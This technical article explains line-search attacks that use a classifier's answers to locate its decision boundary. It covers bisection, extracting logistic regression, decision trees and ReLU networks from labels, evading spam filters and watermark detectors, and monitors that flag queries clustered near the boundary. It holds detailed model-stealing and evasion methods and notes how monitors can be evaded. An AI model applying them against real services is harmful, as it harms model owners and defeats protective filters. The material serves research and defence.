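# Line-search attacks on decision boundaries and the monitoring of queries near the boundary

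## Decision boundaries and attackers with query access

A line-search attack sends inputs to a classifier and uses its answers to find where they change. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts e-mail into spam and legitimate mail, and a watermark detector sorts images or recordings by whether they carry a hidden pattern. Many classifiers run on a server or inside a sealed device, so outsiders can use them without seeing how they work. An outsider who has two inputs with different answers can keep halving the line between them to close in on a point where the answer changes. With enough such points, the outsider can copy the classifier or alter an input just enough to get a different answer.

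These searches send many queries near the decision boundary, where ordinary users send few, so a defender who monitors that region can detect them. This kind of monitoring began with watermark detectors, and machine learning researchers adopted it later. An attacker can evade it by training an imitation of the classifier and running the search on that instead.

### Scores, classes and the boundary

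Most classifiers work in two steps. A function $F$ turns the input $x$, a list of numbers such as pixel values or word counts, into a score, and a simple rule turns the score into a class. With two classes the rule is usually a threshold. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, label malicious inputs $+1$ and legitimate ones $-1$, and their rule is

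$$f(x) = -1 \text{ if } F(x) < 0, \text{ and } +1 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the class switches, here the inputs with $F(x) = 0$.

Take a filter that uses only two measurements of a message and computes $F(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$. On a sheet of graph paper the boundary is the straight line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 10$, and the filter blocks everything on one side of it. A message at the point $(4, 2)$ has a score of 10, so the filter blocks it. The shortest way out runs at right angles to the line. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the general formula for a linear score with weights $a$:

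$$r = -\frac{F(x)}{\|a\|^2}\, a.$$

With $a = (3, 4)$ this gives $r = (-1.2, -1.6)$, a step of length 2 that lands exactly on the line. The filter lets the message through if the step goes any further in the same direction.

With more than two classes, the classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. The boundary between two classes lies where their scores tie for first place. In a neural network the scores are not linear, so the boundary curves. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues treat the boundary as flat near the current input, step to that flat approximation, and repeat until the class changes. For GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, the changes they found were on average about 0.2% of the length of the original image, with both measured as vectors. The boundary therefore passes very close to ordinary images in at least one direction. But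 their method needs the gradient of the score, the direction in which it changes fastest, and computing the gradient requires access to the network's internals.

### What an outsider can see

Query access is the ability to submit inputs to a model and see its answers without seeing the model itself. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied companies that sold this access. At the time, Google charged at least 50 cents per thousand queries. The services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned a precise confidence value along with the class, which revealed a great deal about the model.

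The clearest case is logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score $F(x)$ into a confidence between 0 and 1 by the formula $1/(1+e^{-F(x)})$. Inverting the formula recovers $F(x)$, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with $d$ features has $d + 1$ unknowns, and $d + 1$ random queries are almost always enough to solve for them, which means three queries for the two-measurement filter above. Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack on Amazon's service, using a digit-recognition model they had trained themselves as the victim. They needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to obtain a copy that matched the model on every input they tested.

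A hard label gives only the predicted class. Confidence scores shrink as an input nears the boundary, so an attacker can tell whether a change has moved the input closer. A hard label changes only when the input crosses the boundary, so it shows which side the input is on but not how far away it is. Withholding confidence scores is the obvious defence, and Tramèr and colleagues tested it. Their label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries but still produced copies that agreed with the target on more than 99% of the input space, for several kinds of model.

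Recent work on altering inputs finds a gap of similar size. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the best attacks that see scores need dozens of queries, while attacks that see only labels need thousands. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) says label-only attacks can take up to tens of thousands of queries, most of them highly similar to one another, but still calls label-only access the most realistic threat. Papers disagree somewhat about where defenders should focus. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) concentrates on attackers who see scores, because their attacks are generally stronger and harder to stop. Label-only access is the natural setting for line searches, though, since an attacker who sees scores has quicker methods.

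Formal versions of this setting usually give the attacker at least one starting example in addition to the classifier's answers. In *GuidedRay* (2026), the attacker sees only the top label and has a fixed number of queries, but starts with at least one image that the classifier already assigns to the target class. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) likewise gives the attacker one malicious and one harmless example. These examples matter because the line between two inputs that the classifier labels differently must cross the decision boundary.

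A more questionable assumption is that the attacker can set every feature at will, which Lowd and Meek concede is an idealisation. A spammer, for example, cannot write a message with 2.8 links in it. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, in which the attacker supplies the features, from indirect queries, in which the attacker supplies a raw object and the service computes its features by a method the attacker may not know.

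### The attacker's two goals

The first goal is evasion, changing an input as little as possible so that the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Write $t$ for the change, $d(t)$ for its size and $y^*$ for the wanted class. The attacker looks for

$$\arg\min_t\; d(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+t) = y^*.$$

Lowd and Meek studied this problem for an attacker who sees only labels. In their running example, a spammer has an ideal sales pitch, and each change to it makes it sell a little less. The best change depends on how its size is measured. In the two-measurement filter, the shortest straight-line step was $(-1.2, -1.6)$. If the cost is instead the total amount of change, that step costs 2.8, while leaving $x_1$ alone and lowering $x_2$ by 2.5 costs only 2.5. Lowd and Meek showed that, for any linear classifier whose features vary continuously and whose costs add up in this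 way, the attacker needs to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

Biggio and colleagues argue that an attacker should fix a maximum distance from the original and, within it, seek the input that the classifier gets wrong with the most confidence. They object to the minimal change as the attacker's goal because a defender can catch an input that has barely crossed the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly. Their approach is sound for an attacker who sees scores or has a good imitation of the model, but one who sees only labels cannot read off confidence and has to find the boundary before choosing how far beyond it to go.

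Extraction is the other goal: building a copy $\hat f$ that disagrees with $f$ on as few inputs as possible. Tramèr and colleagues measure the disagreement over a set of inputs $U$,

$$R(f,\hat f) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U} d\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big),$$

where $d$ is now 0 if the two classes agree and 1 if they differ. They draw $U$ either from typical inputs or uniformly from the whole input space, for which 10,000 points gave stable figures. The two can come apart, because a copy may do well wherever real data lie and badly everywhere else.

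*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two reasons for copying a model, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a model that does the job without paying for it, and has no use for the original's mistakes. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants the copy to make the same mistakes, because an input that fools the copy is then more likely to fool the original.

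An attacker who sees only labels can't recover the exact weights, because doubling every number in the example filter, to $6x_1 + 8x_2 - 20$, changes no answer. The attacker can recover at most the boundary, and sometimes even that takes too many queries. Jagielski and colleagues construct small neural networks, of width $3k$, that take on the order of $p^k$ queries to extract even when the attacker sees scores, where $p$ is the number of values a feature can take. For 8-bit pixels and $k = 10$, that is more than $10^{24}$ queries. This is a worst case, built by hiding the network's behaviour in a tiny part of the input space, and we can infer little from it about networks that people train for practical use.

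A good copy of the classifier makes evasion easy, since the attacker can search the copy at leisure, but evasion does not require one. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) gives algorithms that provably find a nearly minimal evasion without reconstructing the boundary when one of the two classes forms a convex region (one without dents or holes).

### Watermark detectors as classifiers

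A digital watermark is a faint pattern that an owner adds to an image, sound or video, for instance to enforce copyright. A scheme called additive spread spectrum is the simplest to analyse, and Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues, in *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks*, use it as their main example. The signal $x$ is a list of $L$ numbers. The owner draws a secret pattern $w$ of the same length, in which every entry is either $+\gamma$ or $-\gamma$, and publishes $x + w$. To test some signal $y$, the detector multiplies it with the pattern entry by entry, adds up the products, and compares the sum with a threshold $\eta$:

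$$\langle y, w\rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i w_i > \eta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \text{watermarked.}$$

This method can detect a pattern too faint to notice because the pattern's contributions to the sum all add up, while the signal's mostly cancel. Suppose that $L = 10{,}000$, $\gamma = 1$, and the entries of the unmarked signal vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 10. Without the watermark, the sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000. The watermark adds $L\gamma^2 = 10{,}000$, so a threshold of 5,000 is five standard deviations from either mean.

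This is a linear classifier with the watermark as its weights. The boundary $\langle y, w\rangle = \eta$ is a hyperplane, the counterpart in many dimensions of the line on graph paper, and $w$ is perpendicular to it. The formula for the shortest step applies unchanged. For a typical marked signal in the example, the smallest change that defeats the detector is to subtract half the watermark, which alters each entry by 0.5. An attacker who works out the boundary's orientation has found the secret pattern except for its strength, and can remove it from other signals or forge it onto them.

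Users of a watermarking system often have only black-box access to the detector. Tondi and colleagues mention the DVD copyright system, where outsiders see only whether the detector found a mark. The watermarking literature calls a detector used this way an oracle. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) points out that a detector seldom needs to return more than yes or no, which is why watermarking researchers concentrated on hard labels while much of machine learning was studying attackers with fuller access.

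In *Forgotten Siblings* (2018), Quiring, Arp and Rieck argue that researchers in machine learning and digital watermarking had been solving the same problems without noticing. They present the attacks from both fields side by side, with $g$ for the watermark detector and $\tilde x$ for a marked signal.

| | Machine learning | Watermarking |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the boundary | Evasion: smallest $t$ with $f(x+t) = y^*$ | Watermark removal, or oracle attack: smallest $t$ with $g(\tilde x+t) =$ unmarked |
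| Rebuilding the boundary | Extraction: $\hat f$ that agrees with $f$ | Watermark estimation: $\hat g$ that agrees with $g$ |

The formulas match line for line, so an attack that uses only inputs and answers also applies when one replaces $g$ with $f$. A defence that uses only queries may also apply.

Learned classifiers and watermark detectors present an attacker with similar boundaries, but those boundaries are created differently. A learned boundary has to separate the training data, and its designer cannot move it far without making the classifier worse. A watermark's designer has much more freedom, as long as detection stays reliable, and researchers have proposed polynomial and even fractal boundaries. Quiring and colleagues therefore warn that defences that replace the boundary may not work for learned classifiers. This difference has shrunk since they wrote, because many image watermarks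 now come from a trained pair of neural networks, one to embed the pattern and one to read it. Quiring and colleagues also note that an attacker who learns part of a classifier's training data gains an advantage, whereas one who obtains the watermark or the original image has already won.

### False alarms and missed detections

A watermark detector can raise a false alarm, by reporting a watermark in an unmarked signal, or miss the watermark in a marked one. In the example above, each error happens about three times in ten million. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and missed detections more common.

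The terms "false alarm" and "missed detection" also apply to a monitor, a second program that examines the queries to decide whether someone is attacking the first. Tondi and colleagues call it a metadetector. It takes a batch of $N$ queries, which may contain both marked and unmarked signals, and tests the hypothesis that honest users sent them. Here a false alarm means flagging an honest batch, and a missed detection means letting an attacker's batch through. Tondi and colleagues consider responses that include banning the user, so a false alarm can lock out someone who did nothing wrong.

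For this reason they treat the two errors unequally, following the Neyman-Pearson approach. The defender sets a limit on the probability of a false alarm, then picks the test within that limit that misses the fewest attacks. The limit usually has to be very low because attacks are rare. If a service handles a million batches a day and ten of them are attacks, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 10,000 legitimate batches to catch at most ten attacks.

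A single suspicious query is weak evidence of an attack. An honest user may submit a watermarked photograph so heavily compressed that it sits right at the boundary, and the detector cannot distinguish it from an attacker's query. Monitoring therefore has to look for evidence across a batch of queries.

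## How a line search finds the boundary and rebuilds a model

A search called bisection finds one point on the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the line between two inputs that the classifier labels differently. An attacker learns little about the classifier from one point, but can combine many to work out the shape of the boundary and, for some models, every weight.

### Bisection

The procedure takes two inputs $a$ and $b$ with different answers, and a precision $e$.

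1. Query the midpoint $m = (a+b)/2$.
2. If the answer matches that of $a$, replace $a$ with $m$. Otherwise replace $b$ with $m$.
3. Stop if $a$ and $b$ are now no more than $e$ apart. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The two ends always have different answers, so the remaining segment always contains a crossing. After $k$ queries a segment of length $D$ has shrunk to $D/2^k$, and the search therefore takes

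$$k = \lceil \log_2 (D/e) \rceil$$

queries. Suppose that a segment runs from 0, where a spam filter lets the message through, to 100, where the filter blocks it. The segment is perpendicular to the boundary and crosses it at 30. For a precision of 0.1 the attacker needs $\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$, or ten queries. Testing points 0.1 apart from one end would take about 300.

| Query | Position | Answer | Distance from boundary | Remaining segment |
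|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | blocked | 20 | 0 to 50 |
| 2 | 25 | passed | 5 | 25 to 50 |
| 3 | 37.5 | blocked | 7.5 | 25 to 37.5 |
| 4 | 31.25 | blocked | 1.25 | 25 to 31.25 |
| 5 | 28.125 | passed | 1.875 | 28.125 to 31.25 |
| 6 | 29.688 | passed | 0.313 | 29.688 to 31.25 |
| 7 | 30.469 | blocked | 0.469 | 29.688 to 30.469 |
| 8 | 30.078 | blocked | 0.078 | 29.688 to 30.078 |
| 9 | 29.883 | passed | 0.117 | 29.883 to 30.078 |
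| 10 | 29.980 | passed | 0.020 | 29.980 to 30.078 |

The distance to the boundary can grow from one query to the next, as it does between the second and third, but query number $n$ is never farther away than $D/2^n$. The later queries therefore cluster around the crossing, and a margin monitor checks for this clustering. If the segment isn't perpendicular to the boundary, the queries are even closer to it. At 60 degrees from the perpendicular, every distance in the table halves.

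Each further decimal digit of precision takes only 3.3 more queries per search. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of precision on an attack against a small network with 2,048 inputs. Tightening the precision of their searches from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-14}$ increased the total number of queries by 14% and reduced the largest error in the recovered weights by a factor of about 160.

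Attackers without a starting pair have to find one. Chen and colleagues start from a random input and move along a random direction, forwards or backwards, until the answer changes. An attacker facing a watermark detector already has a marked signal. Mansour and Tewfik describe a pirate in *Secure Detection of Public Watermarks with Fractal Decision Boundaries* who alters the signal slightly until the detector misses the watermark, then moves back and forth across the boundary to locate a point on it.

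A segment may cross a winding boundary three times, but bisection will find only one of the crossings and give no sign that the other two exist. This can't happen with a flat boundary, which is one reason the earliest attacks were on linear detectors and classifiers.

### Rebuilding a flat boundary

A flat boundary in $N$ dimensions has $N$ unknowns once we ignore its overall scale, and each boundary point supplies one equation. Take the filter from the previous section, which blocks messages when $3x_1 + 4x_2 > 10$. Suppose that two line searches end at the points $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 2.5)$. The attacker writes the unknown boundary as $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 = 1$ and obtains

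$$2a_1 + a_2 = 1, \qquad 2.5\,a_2 = 1.$$

The solution, $a = (0.3, 0.4)$, describes the same line. One earlier answer completes the copy by showing which side of the line the filter blocks.

Mansour and Tewfik point out that if a watermark detector compares a correlation with a threshold, $N$ distinct boundary points determine its boundary, where $N$ is the number of entries in the signal. With more than $N$ points, an attacker can use a least-squares fit to average out the small errors that bisection leaves. Some researchers had proposed detectors whose score is a quadratic function of the signal, to make the secret harder to estimate. Mansour and Tewfik say that an attack on these requires $N^2$ points or more. About half as many should be enough in principle, since the products $r_n r_m$ and $r_m r_n$ are the same and share one unknown coefficient. For a signal with 10,000 entries, an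 attacker therefore needs 10,000 boundary points for a linear detector and 50 to 100 million for a quadratic one. The quadratic equations also magnify rounding errors, so Mansour and Tewfik expect an attacker to need extra points for a stable fit, but they don't regard these numerical difficulties as a form of security.

The sensitivity attack, which Cox and Linnartz proposed in 1997, finds one boundary point and then explores around it, so the attacker does not need to run every search from scratch. As Tondi and colleagues describe it, the attack changes one component of the signal at a time and uses the detector's answers to learn the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Kalker and colleagues followed with another attack on watermark detectors in 1998.

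This takes few queries for additive spread spectrum. In the earlier example, with 10,000 entries and a threshold of 5,000, bisection might bring the attacker to a signal whose sum is 5,001. The attacker then lowers one entry by 2. If the pattern has $+1$ at that place, the sum falls to 4,999 and the detector no longer finds the watermark. If it has $-1$, the sum rises to 5,003 and the detector still finds it. Each query therefore reveals one entry, and 10,000 queries reveal the whole pattern.

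In most linear classifiers the weights differ in size as well as sign, so each one takes a short line search instead of a single query. Chen and colleagues set out the calculation for 2024's neural network attacks, but it works on any linear classifier. From a boundary point, the attacker changes the first feature by some amount $s_1$, which moves the input off the boundary. A line search along feature $i$ then finds the change $s_i$ that brings it back. The two changes cancel, so

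$$s_1 w_1 + s_i w_i = 0, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad \frac{w_i}{w_1} = -\frac{s_1}{s_i}.$$

In the spam filter, raising the first measurement by 1 moves the boundary point $(2, 1)$ to $(3, 1)$, which the filter blocks. A line search along the second measurement then finds the boundary at $(3, 0.25)$, a change of $-0.75$. The ratio of the second weight to the first is therefore $1/0.75 = 4/3$, which is correct. With $d$ features, the attack needs about $d$ line searches, or $d \log_2(D/e)$ queries. At 20 queries per search, an attack on a classifier with 10,000 features needs about 200,000 queries.

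Lowd and Meek analysed this approach for linear classifiers in 2005. Their spammer first turns the harmless starting message into the blocked one, one feature at a time, until the classifier's answer changes. This takes at most $d$ queries. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight, so the spammer uses it as the reference feature, in the role of $w_1$ above. If the largest allowed change to another feature doesn't bring the message back across the boundary, the spammer treats that feature's weight as zero.

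They wanted the weights only to evade the filter. They proved that when features are continuous, an attacker can get a message past the filter at a cost as close to the minimum as the attacker likes, using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features. The result does not carry over to features that are either present or absent, such as words in an e-mail, because there is no midpoint to query. For that case they gave a different algorithm, which guarantees a cost of at most twice the minimum when every change has the same cost.

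### Searching along many lines at once

Nelson and colleagues' algorithms in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* skip this reconstruction but require one of the two classes to be convex. The blocked class might be convex if, for example, a filter blocks everything within a certain distance of a known attack.

Suppose the blocked class is convex and the size of a change is the sum of the amounts by which all $d$ features change. The attacker picks a trial size $C$ and tests each feature in turn, with one query that raises it by $C$ and another that lowers it by $C$, leaving the other features unchanged. This takes up to $2d$ queries.

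If the filter blocks all $2d$ trial points, these queries rule out every change costing $C$ or less. Any such change is a weighted average of the trial points, and a convex blocked region that contains those points also contains all their weighted averages. The attacker then raises $C$. If the filter passes one of the trial points, the attacker has an evasion at cost $C$ and lowers $C$ to look for one that costs less. The attacker can drop any direction that the filter blocked at $C$, since its boundary crossing must lie farther out.

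The procedure is a bisection on the cost along many lines together. Running $L$ rounds on every direction would take about $2dL$ queries. Nelson and colleagues reduced this to the order of $L + 2d\sqrt{L}$ by narrowing the cost along one direction for several steps before testing it on the others. With $d = 100$ features and $L = 16$ rounds, that is roughly 800 queries instead of 3,200, leaving out constant factors.

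If the attacker instead measures a change by its straight-line length, the same $2d$ blocked answers rule out only changes shorter than $C/\sqrt{d}$. With 100 features, an evasion one tenth the size of the trial could still exist. The method therefore suits a spammer who wants to alter few words better than an attacker who wants an altered image to look the same overall. Large neural networks also rarely have a convex class, so attacks on images need other ways to follow the boundary.

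### Finding every leaf of a decision tree

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests to single features, such as whether an applicant's income is below 50. The results lead to a leaf, which holds the prediction. With numerical features, each leaf corresponds to a box in the input space whose sides are the thresholds in the tests.

Tramèr and colleagues devised an attack that recovers these boxes through BigML's prediction service. Quiring and colleagues explain that each confidence value the service returned belongs to a particular leaf, so the attacker can tell leaves apart even when they predict the same class.

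Take a small tree that decides on loans:

- If the applicant is under 30, it refuses with 90% confidence (leaf A).
- If the applicant is 30 or over with an income below 50, it refuses with 70% confidence (leaf B).
- If the applicant is 30 or over with an income of 50 or more, it approves with 85% confidence (leaf C).

The attacker queries an applicant aged 40 with an income of 60 and lands in leaf C. Holding the age at 40, the attacker then tries the lowest and highest possible incomes. The lowest gives leaf B and the highest gives leaf C, so the attacker bisects the range between them and finds a threshold at 50. Next the attacker holds the income at 60, varies the age, and finds a threshold at 30, with leaf A on the other side. The attacker adds leaves A and B to a list, searches from a point in each in the same way, and stops when the list is empty.

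The attacker varies one feature and holds the others fixed, so any change of leaf along the line comes from a threshold on that feature. If the midpoint lands in a different leaf from both endpoints, there must be a threshold on each side of it, so the attacker bisects both halves recursively.

Searches along these lines cover only a small part of the space, but they can still find the tree's leaves because they cross every question in the tree. If the attacker knows a leaf on one side of a question, changing the feature in that question just enough to reverse the answer leads to a leaf on the other side, and one of the attacker's searches runs along exactly that line. The attack can miss only leaves that are narrower than the precision of the search or that share both their class and their confidence value with another leaf.

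Quiring and colleagues ran the attack on trees they had trained on five public datasets. Without a defence, the attack recovered every leaf each time. The last column gives the number of queries divided by the number of leaves and features.

| Dataset | Features | Leaves (average) | Queries | Queries per leaf and feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 4.6 | 108 | 5.9 |
| Carseats | 8 | 13.2 | 871 | 8.2 |
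| College | 17 | 18.8 | 2,216 | 6.9 |
| Orange Juice | 11 | 59.0 | 4,804 | 7.4 |
| Wine Quality | 11 | 89.4 | 9,615 | 9.8 |

The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of leaves times the number of features, with six to ten queries for each leaf-feature pair. That is fewer than a full bisection would take, probably because many leaves have no threshold on many of the features, and two queries at the ends of the range are enough to confirm that.

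Many of the boundaries in this attack separate leaves that give the same decision, so they are not decision boundaries. At an income of 20, the loan tree refuses applicants on both sides of the age threshold, so an attacker who saw only hard labels would not notice the threshold. To detect the attack, a defender has to watch the borders between leaves as well as those between classes. Withholding the confidence values would stop this attack, although other methods can still copy a tree approximately from its labels.

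### Neural networks from hard labels

In 2024, Chen and colleagues published the first attack to get around hard labels, which they noted several papers on extracting neural networks had treated as a defence against exact copying. That attack and its successors apply to networks of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the neuron is active) or zero otherwise (it is inactive). The network is a linear function as long as no neuron switches between the two states, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces and bends only where a neuron switches.

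The 2024 attack by Chen and colleagues collects boundary points by bisection and applies the feature-by-feature method to the flat piece around each one. Each piece yields a combination of the network's weights that depends on which neurons are active there. The attacker can't see which neurons are active, so they have to try possible assignments until one produces a consistent network. For $n$ neurons in $k$ hidden layers, the computation grows as $n \cdot 2^{n^2+n+k}$. Four neurons in one layer take about 8 million steps, while ten would take more than $10^{34}$, so the experiments stopped at four. The attack also handled only two-class classifiers.

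Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, removed the guesswork by using the bends. A bend shows the attacker where a neuron inside the network switches, even though the network returns only a label. The attack goes through these steps:

1. Find a boundary point by bisection, move a little way in a random direction, and bisect again to find a second boundary point nearby.
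2. Continue along the line through the two points. The line stays on the boundary as long as the boundary is flat and leaves it where the boundary bends.
3. On each side of the bend, find the direction perpendicular to the boundary. This takes one line search per input feature, as in the sensitivity attack.
4. Intersect the two flat pieces to obtain the crease between them.
5. Collect many creases and work out which of them belong to the same neuron.

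In three dimensions a crease is a line, and the neuron switches between active and inactive at a plane that contains this line. With only one crease known, the plane could still rotate around it, like a door on a hinge. A second crease from the same neuron fixes the plane, which gives the neuron's weights except for their scale and sign. The scale does not matter, because the next layer can compensate for it. The attacker has to find the sign, which determines the side of the plane where the neuron is active, before moving on to the next layer.

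To find the neuron's sign, Carlini and colleagues follow the boundary away from the crease in both directions and measure how far they get before a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. The next bend tends to come sooner on the active side, because there the neuron that caused the crease adds to the changes that later layers receive. For the hardest neuron they examined, this happened in only 59% of comparisons, so they take a majority vote over hundreds of creases.

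The researchers tested the method on a network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters, trained to recognise small colour photographs, and recovered the weights and signs correctly. An outsider could not have carried out this attack, because the researchers took shortcuts to save time. They computed perpendicular directions from the network's internals instead of by bisection, skipped the full sorting of creases by neuron, and assumed at each layer that they had recovered the previous ones perfectly. They later added a demonstration that used only queries, on a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Instead of training that network, they chose orthogonal weights, which make the signs much easier to recover.

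Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that trained networks also contain neurons that are active for practically every input. A neuron that never switches creates no bend, so the attack cannot find its weights. The number of queries needed to catch such a neuron switching grows exponentially with the depth of its layer, which contradicts the claim in the title of the Carlini paper. Neurons that are never active don't hinder the attack because they contribute nothing to the output, but a single neuron that is always active can stop the attack from reaching the next layer. Ito and colleagues instead infer the missing weights from bends caused by neurons in the next layer. Their copy may be wrong on inputs that would switch the neuron off, but such inputs are extremely rare.

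Two papers from the second half of 2026 carried out more of the attack with queries alone. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, concentrated on sorting the creases. Their method sorted 2,000 creases in about a minute, while the original would have taken about 847 hours. They used it on a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons and recovered the weights, up to sign, for the first two layers and 26 neurons of the third. They also extracted the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, an early network for reading digits. These layers apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so creases from different neurons can help determine the same weights.

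Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) were the first to completely extract trained deep networks from labels alone, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They replaced the walk along the boundary with a calculation on creases the attacker already has. A neuron contributes to the boundary's direction only on its active side, so the angle between its weights and the perpendicular varies more from crease to crease on that side. With 50 creases per neuron, this method got 506 of 510 signs right with no additional queries, while the walk got 337 right.

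| Attack | Target | What the attack recovered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | 4 neurons, 25,120 inputs, random weights | the whole network | 107 million |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | 832 neurons, trained | all weights, with access to internals | no total given |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 4 layers of 64 neurons, trained | layer 1, up to sign | 21 million |
| | | layer 2, up to sign | 1.8 billion |
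| | | 26 neurons of layer 3, up to sign | 4.9 billion |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | LeNet-5 | convolutional layers | 2.1 billion |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 4 layers of 16 neurons, trained | all but inactive and rarely active neurons | 5.3 billion |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 6 layers of 16 neurons, trained | all but inactive and rarely active neurons | 106 billion |

Nearly all the queries in the last two rows went into collecting creases, at about 265,000 queries per crease. Most of those queries were used to find perpendicular directions one input at a time, and these networks had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small grey image. The networks with four hidden layers took 20,000 creases and those with six took 400,000. At 50 cents per thousand queries, Google's lowest price in 2016, the smaller extraction would cost about $2.7 million and the larger one about $53 million. Each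 would yield a network of roughly 14,000 parameters that anyone with the training data could produce on a laptop. This makes no sense for a thief, and might be worth the money only to someone who needs an exact copy.

The copies that Ito and colleagues obtained agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs. The inputs were random noise, though, and the researchers also used random noise to decide which neurons were active too rarely to count. Some of those neurons may respond more often to real pictures, and the copies would then agree with the originals less often on those pictures. The weights that the researchers did recover were accurate to about five decimal places.

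All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows how many layers and neurons the network has, and can submit any numbers as input, to many decimal places. The second assumption fails for a service that accepts only ordinary image files. A pixel in such a file usually has 256 levels, so a bisection along one pixel ends after eight queries with an error of up to a whole level, whereas Chen and colleagues worked with precisions of $10^{-12}$ and finer. This rounding would blur the bends that the later attacks depend on. It hinders evasion much less, because the attacker only needs an input on the right side of the boundary.

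## Following a curved boundary to a small change

An attacker can disguise a single image without the classifier's weights. Bisecting between the image and any input from another class immediately gives a misclassified input, but usually one far from the original. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge note in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that a line search in a random direction can fool image classifiers, but only with very visible changes, orders of magnitude larger than in other attacks.

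In the spam filter from the earlier sections, the blocked message is at $(4, 2)$. Bisecting towards an empty message at $(0, 0)$ ends at the boundary point $(2, 1)$, which is 2.24 away from the original. The nearest boundary point, $(2.8, 0.4)$, is 2 away. These distances are close because there are only two measurements. A standard colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and a random direction in so many dimensions runs almost parallel to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the point where that direction crosses it is typically hundreds of times farther away than the nearest point.

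The shortest way to a flat boundary is along its perpendicular, which an attacker needs to work out only once. On a curved boundary the perpendicular changes from place to place, so the attacker goes round a loop:

1. Bisect between the original and a misclassified input to reach the boundary.
2. Estimate the direction of the boundary there.
3. Step to a misclassified input from which the next bisection should end closer to the original.
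4. Go back to step 1.

The loop stops making progress once the line from the original input meets the boundary at a right angle, because small moves along the boundary no longer shorten the distance. A winding boundary may have several such points, and the attacker can end up at one that isn't the nearest to the original.

### The Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack

Watermarking researchers built this loop first. The sensitivity attack of 1997 mainly threatened spread-spectrum detectors, whose boundaries are flat. *The blind Newton sensitivity attack* (Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, 2006) proposed a version that needs only the detector's yes-or-no answers. An attacker can use it to remove or forge watermarks without knowing how the detector computes those answers.

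The attacker searches over directions. For any direction $s$, bisection finds the factor $\alpha$ at which the changed signal $y + \alpha s$ reaches the boundary. The squared length of that change, $D(s) = \|\alpha s\|^2$, is the cost of leaving in direction $s$, and the attacker wants the direction with the lowest cost. To find out how the cost depends on component $i$, the attacker changes that component by a small amount $\delta$, bisects again and computes

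$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial s_i} \approx \frac{D(s + \delta e_i) - D(s)}{\delta},$$

where $e_i$ is a step of length 1 in component $i$ alone.

In the spam filter, the squared distance to the boundary along the direction $(-2, -1)$ is 5. Adding 0.1 to the first component lowers it to 4.90, and adding 0.1 to the second instead raises it to 5.22. With smaller changes, the ratio of the change in squared distance to the change in the component approaches $-1$ for the first component and $2$ for the second, so the gradient is $(-1, 2)$. Subtracting half of the gradient from the direction gives $(-1.5, -2)$, which points at the nearest boundary point, at a squared distance of 4.

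The factor of one half happens to be ideal here. In general the attacker updates the direction by

$$s_{k+1} = s_k - \xi\, B^{-1}\, \nabla D(s_k),$$

where $\xi$ is a step size. In Newton's method, $B$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. It shortens the step where the slope of $D$ changes quickly and lengthens it where the slope changes slowly. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has nearly 70 billion second derivatives, so attackers estimate only those on the diagonal of the matrix, or leave them out and find a step size by trial.

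*Putting Reproducible Signal Processing into Practice*, by Barni, Pérez-González and colleagues, describes how a second laboratory rebuilt the attack and tested it on four watermarking schemes. The rebuilt version used only first derivatives and always converged in one iteration. It did about as well as the original on three schemes. The results differed on the fourth, JANIS, which uses a higher-order detection function, but were much closer after the inventors reran their own attack without second derivatives.

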